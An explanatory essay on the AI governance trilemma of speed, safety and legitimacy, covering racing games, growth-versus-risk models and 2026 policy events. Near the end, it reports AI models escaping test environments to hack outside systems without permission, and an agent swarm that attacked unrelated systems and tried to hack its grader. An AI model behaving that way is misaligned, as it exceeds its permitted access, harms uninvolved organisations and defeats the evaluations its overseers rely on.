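# Speed, Safety and Legitimacy in Frontier AI Regulation: Game-Theoretic and Institutional-Design Accounts of the Trilemma

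## Speed, safety and legitimacy: what the trilemma claims

The AI governance trilemma is the claim that a society cannot fully have all three of fast AI progress, adequate safety, and legitimate public control of the technology. On this view, a government that insists on two must accept less of the third. Most writers on the subject focus on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them. They disagree about where the conflict comes from. Some treat it as a fact about powerful technology, others blame competition between companies and states, and a few think rival political camps have got used to assuming it exists.

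The whitepaper that takes this last view also gives one of the fullest statements of the trilemma. Siddarth, Huang and Wang used it to launch the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that develops new methods of collective decision-making, and called the problem the "transformative technology trilemma". They meant any technology likely to alter society significantly, and their examples include birth control, air travel and the Internet as well as AI. The three goals are progress (advancing what the technology can do), participation (public input and self-determination) and safety (avoiding disproportionate risks). They argue that camps which assume these goals conflict end up in one of three failures.

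"Capitalist acceleration" gives up safety for progress. Investors and markets set the direction, the public takes part as consumers and shareholders, and whoever has the money takes the risks. The paper acknowledges that this path decentralises decisions and funds advances such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but warns that a startup could also use CRISPR to edit pathogens, with little regulation or auditing to stop it. Another concern, specific to AI, is that a profit-maximising market would be steering a reward-maximising machine, and both narrow the range of things people value.

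"Authoritarian technocracy" gives up participation for safety. Its supporters would let only a few companies or states develop dangerous technology, because they expect public involvement to be slow, risky or likely to lower the quality of decisions. The paper's main example is China's response to Covid. The paper accepts that central control may make it easier to coordinate against a pandemic, but cites the protests against the zero-Covid policy, its abrupt reversal, and the old problem that central planners cannot gather the information they need.

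In "shared stagnation", society gives up progress for participation. Regulation, antitrust action or a direct halt to investment protects privacy and spreads power, but also deprives people of technologies they turn out to need. The whitepaper's examples include nuclear power and new medicines.

In each of these cases, one goal comes first, one suffers, and one survives at a "basic" level, in the paper's term: acceleration keeps basic participation, technocracy keeps basic progress, and stagnation keeps basic safety. So none of them quite achieves two goals in full and loses the third. The list also omits people who would slow AI down for the sake of safety rather than participation, although that is a common position in the AI debate.

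The authors want a "fourth path" that serves all three goals through better ways of finding out what people value and new kinds of company and funding. They do not promise to remove every trade-off. Where one remains, they want people to settle it by looking at outcomes and carefully gathered preferences, rather than assuming from the start that a goal must be sacrificed. They also offer the trilemma as a companion to differential technological development, the idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. That idea already breaks "progress" into parts that can move at different rates.

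### What the three words cover

In frontier AI, safety means a low probability of severe harm from misuse, accident or loss of control. Speed and legitimacy need more careful definition.

"Speed" can mean speed of development, which is how fast AI capabilities advance and reach users, or speed of rule-making, which is how fast public bodies can make, apply and revise rules. Either can be fast while the other is slow. Mathias Risse, in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, observes that generative AI had somewhat overtaken the European Union's AI Act before the act came into force. In that case, development was faster than rule-making. Piergiuseppe Fortunato, in Social Europe's *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness* (2026), describes a case of the reverse. He recounts that a US Commerce Department directive of June 2026 ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend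 access to its most capable models worldwide, and European users lost access overnight. A public body had acted very fast and kept the technology from users, and the Europeans affected had no say in the decision.

Separating the two speeds reveals a position that the bare trilemma obscures. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, deny that making AI safer requires slowing it down. They propose avoiding heavy regulation in the short term, leaving the speed of development alone, while building the government's capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear.

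A decision is legitimate when the people subject to it have reason to accept it. In *Problem Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf (2006) argues that legitimacy gives people a reason to comply with a policy that goes against their own interests, even when they could easily evade it. Without legitimacy, a free state would be ineffective or would have to become a police state. The need for legitimacy therefore grows with the size of the interests a policy overrides, so decisions about frontier AI need a high degree of it.

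Scharpf distinguishes two grounds for acceptance: input legitimacy, which comes from participation in a process that responds to what the governed want, and output legitimacy, which comes from policies that generally solve common problems. He uses the second term for institutions that reliably push policy towards the common interest, such as courts, independent central banks and regulatory agencies, and warns against confusing it with satisfaction. So a company does not gain output legitimacy by selling a popular chatbot. An expert regulator is also not automatically a technocracy, because an elected legislature sets its purposes and can revoke its independence.

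Vivien Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which concerns the procedure between participation and results. It depends on whether decision-makers work efficiently, answer for what they do, let others see it and stay open to the groups affected. As Schmidt (2019) explains in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, good results can make up for little participation, and wide participation can legitimate a policy that works badly, but even the best procedure can't make up for little participation or bad results. Bad procedure, however, damages the legitimacy that participation and results provide. In 1999 charges of nepotism and abusive contracting forced the European Commission under Jacques Santer to resign, and the scandal obscured its achievements. Schmidt also distinguishes an efficient process from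 an effective policy, since rules can work or fail whether they were made quickly or slowly.

These grounds can conflict. Scharpf notes that constitutions guard against abuse of power by adding actors who can block a decision, and that each additional veto lowers the capacity to act. Britain has few such obstacles, while Germany has so many that reform is very difficult. Schmidt's 2010 paper asks whether participation, procedure and results form a "democratic trilemma" or a "virtuous circle". For example, making European politics more partisan might spoil decisions that experts now handle efficiently, or it might make citizens more willing to accept those decisions. So the legitimacy in a slogan such as "speed, safety, legitimacy" can itself involve trade-offs among these grounds. The Collective Intelligence Project's "participation" is narrower, and close to Scharpf's input legitimacy alone.

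### When a trilemma is real

In a true trilemma, any two of the three goals can be achieved together, but all three cannot. If one of the pairs is also unattainable, the conflict is between those two goals and doesn't involve the third. If nobody can show that achieving all three is impossible, calling the problem a trilemma only means that it is difficult.

The standard example of a trilemma is the "impossible trinity" in international economics, which John Marcus Fleming and Robert Mundell worked out independently in the early 1960s. It holds that a country cannot have a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital and an independent monetary policy at the same time. Suppose interest rates abroad are 5 per cent and the central bank at home wants 2. An investor can borrow 100 at home, change the money, lend it abroad and keep 3 a year. With a fixed exchange rate, the trade carries no currency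 risk as long as the peg holds, so many investors make it, selling the home currency to do so. To hold the peg, the central bank must buy that currency with its foreign reserves. When the reserves run out, the country has to give up one of the three policies.

In the simple model without risk the reasoning comes down to one equation:

home interest rate = foreign interest rate − expected yearly rise of the home currency

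If the country fixes its exchange rate, the last term is zero, so the home interest rate must equal the foreign rate and monetary policy is no longer independent. The same equation shows why each pair works. If the country lets its currency float, it can keep its 2 per cent interest rate, because investors expect the currency to rise by 3 per cent a year, which cancels the profit. If it uses capital controls to block the trade, it can keep both the peg and the 2 per cent rate. If it accepts a 5 per cent rate, it can have the peg and free capital movement, much as each eurozone member does. The impossibility of having all three can therefore be derived, and countries have adopted every pair.

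Anyone proposing an AI version of the trilemma would first need a scale for each goal, because "fully" achieving a goal has no meaning without one. They would then need to show that each pair of goals is attainable, which is more convincing for some pairs than for others. Safety and legitimacy without speed is the easiest pair to picture, because a public could vote to halt development and the halt could hold everywhere. Speed and legitimacy without safety is attainable if legitimacy means participation, since a majority can knowingly choose to run a risk. It is much harder to attain if legitimacy also depends on results, because institutions that let a severe accident happen have failed by that standard too.

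The trilemma's weakest pair is speed and safety. Handing frontier AI to a few trusted experts avoids the delay of consulting anyone else, but those experts may still not know how to make a powerful model safe. If safety work takes time, speed and safety conflict even without public involvement, leaving a two-way trade-off and a separate question about who should decide it. If Winter and Bullock are right that some measures reduce risk with almost no loss of speed, the pair is at least partly attainable. But the case for an unavoidable conflict must then rest on something specific to public control. Delay alone is weak support for it, because a legislature can settle in advance who may decide quickly and on what terms.

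Researchers have proved trilemmas elsewhere in AI, which suggests what proving the governance trilemma would involve. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) considers three properties of a single AI agent: it picks the most useful action, reports its confidence accurately, and acts without asking for approval. If the human in charge enforces a meaningful safety standard and the tasks are truly uncertain, the agent can reach the exact maximum on any two of these but not all three. For instance, an agent that is honest about its doubts must sometimes stop and ask. The impossibility covers only the exact maxima, and below them the agent can give up a little of one property for more of another. A proof of the governance trilemma would probably allow similar trade-offs, and the practical argument would then be about how much safety a month of delay adds.

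A formal model does not guarantee a three-way conflict, though. *Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP* (2026) derives a "regulatory trilemma" among efficient prices, competition and firms' use of powerful AI. It argues that AI makes markets efficient but collusive, because firms can detect and punish a rival that cuts prices. Competition and AI therefore cannot be combined, even without efficient prices, so by the test above this is closer to a dilemma.

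AI policy faces a timing problem whether or not a trilemma exists. In 1980 David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is entrenched and changing it is slow and expensive. *To regulate or not* (2019) cites the dilemma as a reason to study AI races with mathematical models, since data on the outcome do not yet exist. Faster development worsens the dilemma by shortening the period in which people know enough to act and can still change the technology easily. Collingridge proposed keeping technologies flexible, decentralising decisions and limiting the damage from mistakes so that people could learn as they went. This approach is attractive for errors that people can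 survive and correct, but it helps much less when a harm is severe the first time it occurs.

### Other AI trilemmas

Several writers have since used the same word for different sets of goals. Sebastian Mallaby and Sebastian Elbaum of the Council on Foreign Relations published an essay, "The AI Trilemma", in *Foreign Affairs* in February 2026. Mallaby restated the idea in the Council's podcast episode *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"* (2026), saying that American policymakers are trying to stay ahead of China, quell an anxious public and keep innovation alive. His interviewer, Daniel Kurtz-Phelan, listed the goals as innovation (for the lead over China and for growth), protection against a national security catastrophe, and reassurance of the public. Kurtz-Phelan's version is very close to speed, safety and legitimacy, whereas Mallaby's does not list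 safety separately and counts something like speed twice.

The three goals in Fortunato's trilemma are democratic accountability, public control of strategic AI infrastructure, and technological competitiveness. In this account, China gives up accountability, the United States gives up public control, and Europe risks giving up competitiveness. Fortunato concludes that the trade-off follows from choices about ownership, investment and institutions rather than from the technology itself. The evidence could hardly support a claim that the trade-off is unavoidable, because three cases show only that no major power has achieved all three goals so far.

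Risse thinks AI regulation can serve human rights only if a jurisdiction meets three conditions: governance reach (the practical ability to enforce rules on the main developers), technological power (frontier development within its borders or under its authority) and a commitment to rights that binds both state and market. China lacks the commitment to rights, the United States lacks governance reach and the European Union lacks technological power. Risse stresses that each has *at most* two and may fall short on those as well. He says a jurisdiction could in principle meet all three. He keeps the word "trilemma" because the three blocs are the main models available and look fairly stable, so every other country has to position itself among them and accept some disadvantage in doing so.

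Some of the differences between these accounts are only of wording. "Progress" and "innovation" both name speed of development, and "democratic accountability" overlaps heavily with participation. Others change the argument:

- A lead over China, or competitiveness, is a *relative* goal. If every developer slowed by the same amount, progress would suffer and the lead would not.
- Reassuring the public is a different thing from giving it power. A government could calm people with a good advertising campaign.
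- Public control of infrastructure need not be democratic, which is the point of Fortunato's Chinese example.
- Neither Fortunato nor Risse lists a low probability of severe harm as a goal of its own, so nothing in their accounts settles whether safety requires delay.

In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) use "governance trilemma" for a choice among technical feasibility, legal and ethical legitimacy, and economic viability. This choice faces the designer of a data system rather than a society deciding how fast to go.

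### The logic of racing

Arbitrage drives the impossible trinity. In AI, competition is the usual candidate for that role, because a company that takes time over safety or consultation loses ground to one that does not. Game theory gives a precise way to say when this happens.

In this game, companies A and B each choose either to restrain themselves and spend time on safety or to race, developing as fast as they can because the other may otherwise get ahead. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

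| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. Racing therefore gets A 1 more whatever B does, and B faces the same payoffs. So both race and get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by restraining. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual racing is its only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone.

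The table also contains an externality, a harm or benefit of an action that falls on others and that the actor therefore ignores. When A switches from restraint to racing, it gains 1 and B loses 3. Any charge on racing above 1 would reverse both companies' choice, even though the harm it deters is three times as large. People other than A and B may also lose, but the table omits their losses.

Suppose the other numbers stay the same but winning a reckless race is worth 2 instead of 4, perhaps because the winner ends up with a system it cannot control.

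| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does best to restrain if B restrains, but should still race if B races. This makes the game a stag hunt (also called a trust dilemma or an assurance problem), named after a story in which hunters can bring down a stag together or settle for a hare alone. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each side expects. With these numbers, A should restrain only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. (At exactly one half, the two options are worth the same, and there is a third equilibrium in which both sides choose at random.) In the simulations of *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), most pairings of learning players in a one-off stag hunt ended up with the stag, but pairs of simulated AI agents settled for the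 hare.

The remedies differ accordingly. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to restrain is worthless without a penalty, because each side wants to break it even when sure that the other will keep it. In a stag hunt, credible assurance is enough. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield point out that any adjustment that solves the prisoner's dilemma also solves the stag hunt, which is the easier problem. They add that repeating a prisoner's dilemma can turn it into something like a stag hunt. Suppose the game in the first table is repeated against a rival who restrains until betrayed and then races forever. Betrayal earns 4 once and 1 in every later round, while restraint earns 3 in every round, so betrayal stops being the better choice once the chance of another round reaches one in three.

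Researchers disagree about which game describes frontier AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma in order to attack it, and cautions that only the order of the payoffs in such tables should be given weight. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), argue that a race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because the race endangers the racers too. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) frames the question as how much one actor gains by abandoning restraint while everyone else maintains it. That gain is 1 in the first table and minus 1 in the second. The paper considers it plausible that frontier developers would gain, but supports this with informal arguments rather than a general proof.

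A race can also be a third game, Deadlock. In the model behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each player gets 2 per round when both are unsafe and only 1 when both are safe. Over a whole race, two players who are always unsafe can expect 68 each, ignoring the risk of disaster, while two who are always safe can expect 59 each. Since 59 is about 87 per cent of 68, mutual safety is better for them only if unsafe play carries more than about a 13 per cent chance of losing everything. Below that level of risk, both players are better off when both are unsafe, and only outsiders who would share the damage have a reason to stop the race.

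## The case for speed and self-regulation

In Deadlock, both developers gain from racing, and only outsiders have a reason to stop them. But advocates of speed think the people with the most to lose from a slowdown are themselves outsiders, such as patients waiting for a cure or citizens of a country that could fall behind a hostile one. They conclude that companies should develop AI as fast as they can and take charge of its safety themselves, while government deals with harms that have appeared rather than trying to anticipate them.

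### What delay costs

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the argument most bluntly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he wrote that slowing AI will lead to deaths and called deaths that a suppressed AI would have prevented "a form of murder". Suppose AI will eventually yield a cure for a disease that kills a million people a year. If a rule delays the cure by a year, a million people die who would have lived. Nobody can identify those people, so nobody blames the regulator for their deaths. But everyone would know the victims of a dangerous system that the regulator had allowed, so regulators have a standing reason to be too cautious.

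Even some people who want a slowdown accept this drawback of delay. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years but still argues for slowing down.

The economist Tyler Cowen puts more weight on growth. He gives the example that if the American economy had grown one percentage point a year more slowly between 1870 and 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been no richer than Mexicans. Over 120 years, a difference of one point a year compounds to a factor of more than three.

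Slowing frontier development would not necessarily delay the cure by the same amount, though. Hospitals and drug companies have yet to make full use of existing models, and a drug that AI designs in a week still has to go through trials in patients. The argument from lost lives can also support slowing down, since a catastrophe would kill people too, so one has to compare the two risks.

Another argument for speed is competition with rivals. In another 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all. David Sacks, then the White House's "AI and crypto czar", said in July 2025 that the United States wanted to win the global competition for leadership, as CIO Dive reported. The White House's science and technology director called the future "something to be built, not awaited" in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI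 Impact Summit* (2026). Amodei accepts part of this argument, writing that a decision not to build the technology might leave it to authoritarian powers.

This is a good argument against slowing down alone. It is much weaker against slowing down together, which would preserve the lead. It also doesn't show that the leader has to go at full speed. A country two years ahead could spend one of those years on safety and still be ahead, provided it can tell how far behind its rival is.

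Advocates of speed also doubt that regulators know enough yet to write good rules, which is the first half of the Collingridge dilemma. Lawmakers usually have to regulate something they can measure, which may be a poor proxy for danger. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. As developers learn to get more capability out of each operation, that threshold becomes a less reliable indicator of risk. A company's own engineers see new capabilities first and can change a test overnight.

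But regulators know so little partly because the companies hold the information. Requiring companies to report accidents and test results takes hardly any foresight, and it gives regulators the knowledge they need to write better rules. Ignorance is therefore a much stronger reason to delay detailed technical standards than to delay disclosure requirements.

Finally, rules can protect incumbents. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, count the investor Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's business partner, among the critics who warn that government intervention could mainly preserve incumbents and their profits. If an audit costs $20 million, a company with revenue of $20 billion pays 0.1 per cent of its revenue, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million pays 40 per cent. The large company may then welcome the rule. Andreessen likes to call coalitions of people who believe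 in a rule and people who profit from it "Baptists and bootleggers", after the groups that gained from Prohibition.

Lawmakers can soften the problem by exempting small developers. Informal arrangements can favour incumbents too, and unlike a statute, they may not be public for start-ups to read and lobby against. In early August 2026, the largest American AI companies met government officials at the White House and came away with a voluntary framework for frontier models. The government kept the text private, and smaller labs were unhappy about it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). A month later, a coalition of advocates asked President Trump to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected to a confidential process that gives the federal government priority access to frontier systems.

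### How much risk is speed worth?

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones models the trade-off between faster growth and the risk of extinction. In the simplest version, society uses a powerful AI for some number of years and then switches it off. While the AI is on, consumption grows quickly, but each year brings a small chance that everyone dies. A planner who cares about everyone chooses when to switch it off.

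Suppose that AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction. Suppose also that people value a year of life at $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption. A 1 per cent risk of losing it then costs as much as losing 6 per cent of consumption. The gain is 10 per cent, so the planner should go ahead. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, the cost would be 12 per cent, and the planner should never switch the AI on. In general, the planner continues as long as

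growth rate ÷ yearly risk > value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption

The left-hand side stays at 10. The right-hand side starts at 6 and rises, because people who are already rich get less from another 10 per cent of consumption but have just as much to lose by dying. How fast it rises depends on the curvature of utility, γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

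With γ = 1, utility is logarithmic, so a 10 per cent rise in consumption adds the same amount to well-being however rich people are. The ratio rises by 0.1 a year and takes 40 years to get from 6 to 10. With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. The ratio becomes 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 per cent above today's level.

| Curvature (γ) | Years before stopping | Consumption at the end (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
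|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2.4% |

So the same growth and yearly danger can justify a one-in-three or a one-in-forty chance of extinction, depending on the number used for how much people value getting richer. Economists often use values from 1 to 3, and every value in the table falls in that range.

The curvature of utility also limits the value of even unlimited wealth. With γ = 2, utility is 6 today and can never reach 7, however much people consume. An instant jump to unlimited wealth would therefore justify a one-off extinction risk of at most one in seven (about 14 per cent). With γ = 3, the limit is about 8 per cent. With γ = 1, there is no limit, and a large enough gain in wealth justifies any risk short of certainty.

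Advocates of speed have a better argument in longer lives than in economic growth, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. If AI doubled everyone's remaining years, a person who simply counted expected years would accept a risk of up to one half, whatever the value of γ. Jones accordingly finds that the acceptable risk is much higher when AI cuts mortality as well as raising incomes.

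Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model by adding the option of pausing before deployment. In August 2025 he reported a coding error in his results on pauses, and after the correction the best pause was longer than zero in some cases. Jones (2025) considered spending on safety in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* American agencies value a statistical life at around $10 million, so removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head. Anyone who accepts the economics of Jones's first paper should therefore also accept very large spending on safety, which need not slow AI development.

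The model's main weakness as a guide to policy is its assumption that a planner decides for society. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model*, a forum post that adjusts some of its assumptions, also supposes that society can decide collectively, but calls this "a big if". In practice, companies choose the speed, and they don't count the costs as the planner does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster hurts a company only by ending its profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if companies also counted the losses to everybody else. The risk companies take will therefore differ from the risk worth taking for humanity as a whole.

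### Bostrom on timing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to make AI risk a serious subject, has since written a careful argument for moving fairly fast. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, which in this case is ageing and ordinary death. He rejects the comparison to playing Russian roulette.

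The paper takes a person-affecting stance, counting only effects on people who exist now and not the loss of future generations. Its simplest version compares life expectancies. If people today have 40 years left on average and a successful superintelligence would give them 1,400, then launching it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance of success is above 40/1,400, or about 3 per cent, even if the alternative is a roughly 97 per cent risk of everyone dying.

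Some readers took this as a defence of killing nearly everyone to extend the lives of a few. Bostrom answered that the calculation shows only the effect on life expectancy and was never meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. His later models add progress in safety, a preference for benefits that come sooner, differences in the quality of life, and the possibility that the thousandth year of a life is worth less than the fiftieth. In these models, high risks are still often worth taking. Giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best timeline further, since people who are old or ill can't wait long.

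If safety research can reduce the risk of a launch over time, the question becomes when to launch rather than whether to. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or roughly 0.75 per cent. Suppose a launch today would carry a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone. On a rough count, waiting another year is worth it for people alive now only if it cuts that risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points, which is the 0.75 per cent who would die waiting multiplied by the 80 per cent chance that the launch would have saved them. A year could easily achieve that early in a period of good safety research, but it might not once the easy improvements have been made.

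For many of the parameter values he tries, Bostrom finds that the best course is to move quickly to the capability and then pause briefly before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers can learn much more about an existing system than about one that nobody has built. But he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. The paper therefore supports speed only until the capability is reached, and racing companies would have trouble keeping to the pause that follows.

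Leaving out future generations matters a great deal, because if they count, extinction destroys far more than the remaining years of people now alive, and waiting to reduce the risk becomes much more attractive. In a note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse that view too, but put it aside because the text was getting too long. Existing people also care about things that a count of their own years leaves out, such as their grandchildren or the survival of their culture. When a reader worried in the comments that people would use the paper as a general argument for acceleration, Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance as the whole truth, only as one part of a more complicated view.

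The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent, which a surgeon needs from the patient. AI would affect everyone alive, and they would not all accept the same risk. Suppose that AI would add 20 years to each life. An 80-year-old with nine years left could gain from taking a risk of death of up to 69 per cent, while a 20-year-old with 60 years left should refuse anything above 25 per cent. Neither is mistaken, and averaging over the two does not entitle a company to impose the older person's gamble on the younger one.

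How much risk a decision-maker should accept also depends on how many people they care about. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. This complicates the case for self-regulation, because an executive who hopes to live to see the cures AI might bring may sincerely judge a risk worth taking that the public would reject out of concern for its descendants.

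### When waiting is itself dangerous

Jones's planner can end the danger by switching the AI off. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who study the connection between growth and existential risk, point out that danger often can't be ended this way, because some of it comes from being in a certain technological state and lasts as long as society stays there. They call this "state risk". Fudenberg and Koh adopt the term and give the example of AI capabilities that have already outpaced safety, which continue to create risk during a pause.

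Suppose the world faces a 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophe each year until it develops technology that makes it safe. If that takes 20 years, the total risk is about 9.5 per cent. If a slowdown extends this to 40 years, the total rises to about 18 per cent, even though the annual risk is unchanged. The danger may also come from sources other than AI. Cowen has argued that AI can help with other existential risks, and slowing its development would leave the world exposed to pandemics or nuclear war for longer.

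Trammell and Aschenbrenner add an economic reason for speed. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend more on safety. The same diminishing value of consumption makes Jones's planner stop early. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, it can also lead a faster-growing society to take its risks seriously sooner.

Other dangers come from moving to a new technology rather than from the time spent with it. Training a model with unknown properties might be equally risky whether the next one follows in a month or a year. If so, delay doesn't change the risk unless people use the time to learn something.

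The best answer to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's point is that delay gives researchers time to learn. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, weighs this learning against longer exposure to risk in an illustrative scenario with an 18-month period of very rapid progress, using cumulative hazard, the rate of catastrophe added up over time. At full speed, an extra month of delay removes 0.108 of cumulative hazard through better safety knowledge and adds 0.026 through longer exposure, so delay reduces the total. If the period lasts only nine months, the danger is more concentrated and the hazard added by exposure rises to 0.064, which makes the case for delay much closer. If safety research produced no new knowledge, delay would only add exposure. These numbers follow from Gan's assumptions and are not estimates for real systems, but they show that the case for slowing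 down depends on what researchers would do with the time.

### The White House Accord

The American government turned much of this thinking into policy on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, Sundar Pichai for Google, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Elon Musk for xAI. Trump ordered federal agencies on the same day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

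The accord begins from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, in a way that earns the trust of customers and the public. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four layers of controls and audits that each company promises to put in place:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
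2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps" in legislation over time, but the companies commit to them whether or not that happens.

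Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Gan notes that the accord contains no penalties, no limit on the speed of development and no duty to publish the audits. In his model, it does not slow the race.

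The reference to hacking followed Anthropic's disclosure of four cases in which its Claude models got from test environments onto the internet and into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, controls and an internal team may find a problem without anyone fixing it. The accord tries to address this with an outside auditor and a board committee, but a board must also consider shareholders, and the public can't check an unpublished audit.

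The signatories and their allies read the document differently. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Sacks, by then an adviser to Trump, declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". Sacks sees self-regulation as the right arrangement and thinks the accord completes it. Amodei had called for slower frontier development that same month, and the accord doesn't address speed.

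Huang rejected the idea of a trade-off. "Trust and innovation are not in conflict," he said at the White House. "Safety is how trust is earned." This is the best case for self-regulation. Customers won't buy what they don't trust, so a company that cuts corners loses business. The argument works well when customers can tell whether a product is safe and suffer if it isn't. A bank whose AI system leaks its accounts will find another supplier. But the organisations that Claude broke into were not its customers in those tests, so they couldn't respond by refusing to buy. The accord also gives no one outside the companies a way to withhold consent, so the signatories can carry on whether or not the public trusts them.

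## The case for slowing frontier development

Less than three weeks before he signed the accord, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry should slow down because safety work takes time and competition leaves too little of it. Suppose researchers need nine months to test, understand and secure one generation of models. If a new generation arrives every 12 months, they finish with three months to spare. If one arrives every four months, six will appear in two years, and the researchers will have finished only two. A company that waited for its researchers to finish would fall behind.

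AI may also speed up safety research, which would shorten the nine months. But researchers would then be relying on AI systems to find out whether AI systems are trustworthy, and legislatures and courts would be no faster.

Amodei proposes pacing, which means deliberately slowing how fast capabilities improve so that safety work and oversight can keep up. It does not mean halting training or technical progress.

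### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody had a good answer to what researchers would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents and had little capacity for deception, so slowing down to study their alignment (whether they pursue the goals people intend) would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do these things, so researchers can learn from them how training goes wrong. Amodei believes an extra year or two of this work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom recommends a late pause for much the same reason.

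Two developments persuaded Amodei. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI. He writes that this has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, and that it is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic.

The other is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In Amodei's account, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader" evaluating its performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked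 computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

The incident is good evidence that current methods can produce agents that take serious actions nobody wanted. The 6-to-12-month forecast is much less certain, because it depends on how fast capabilities grow and how well defenders use the same models.

### The plan and the employees' statement

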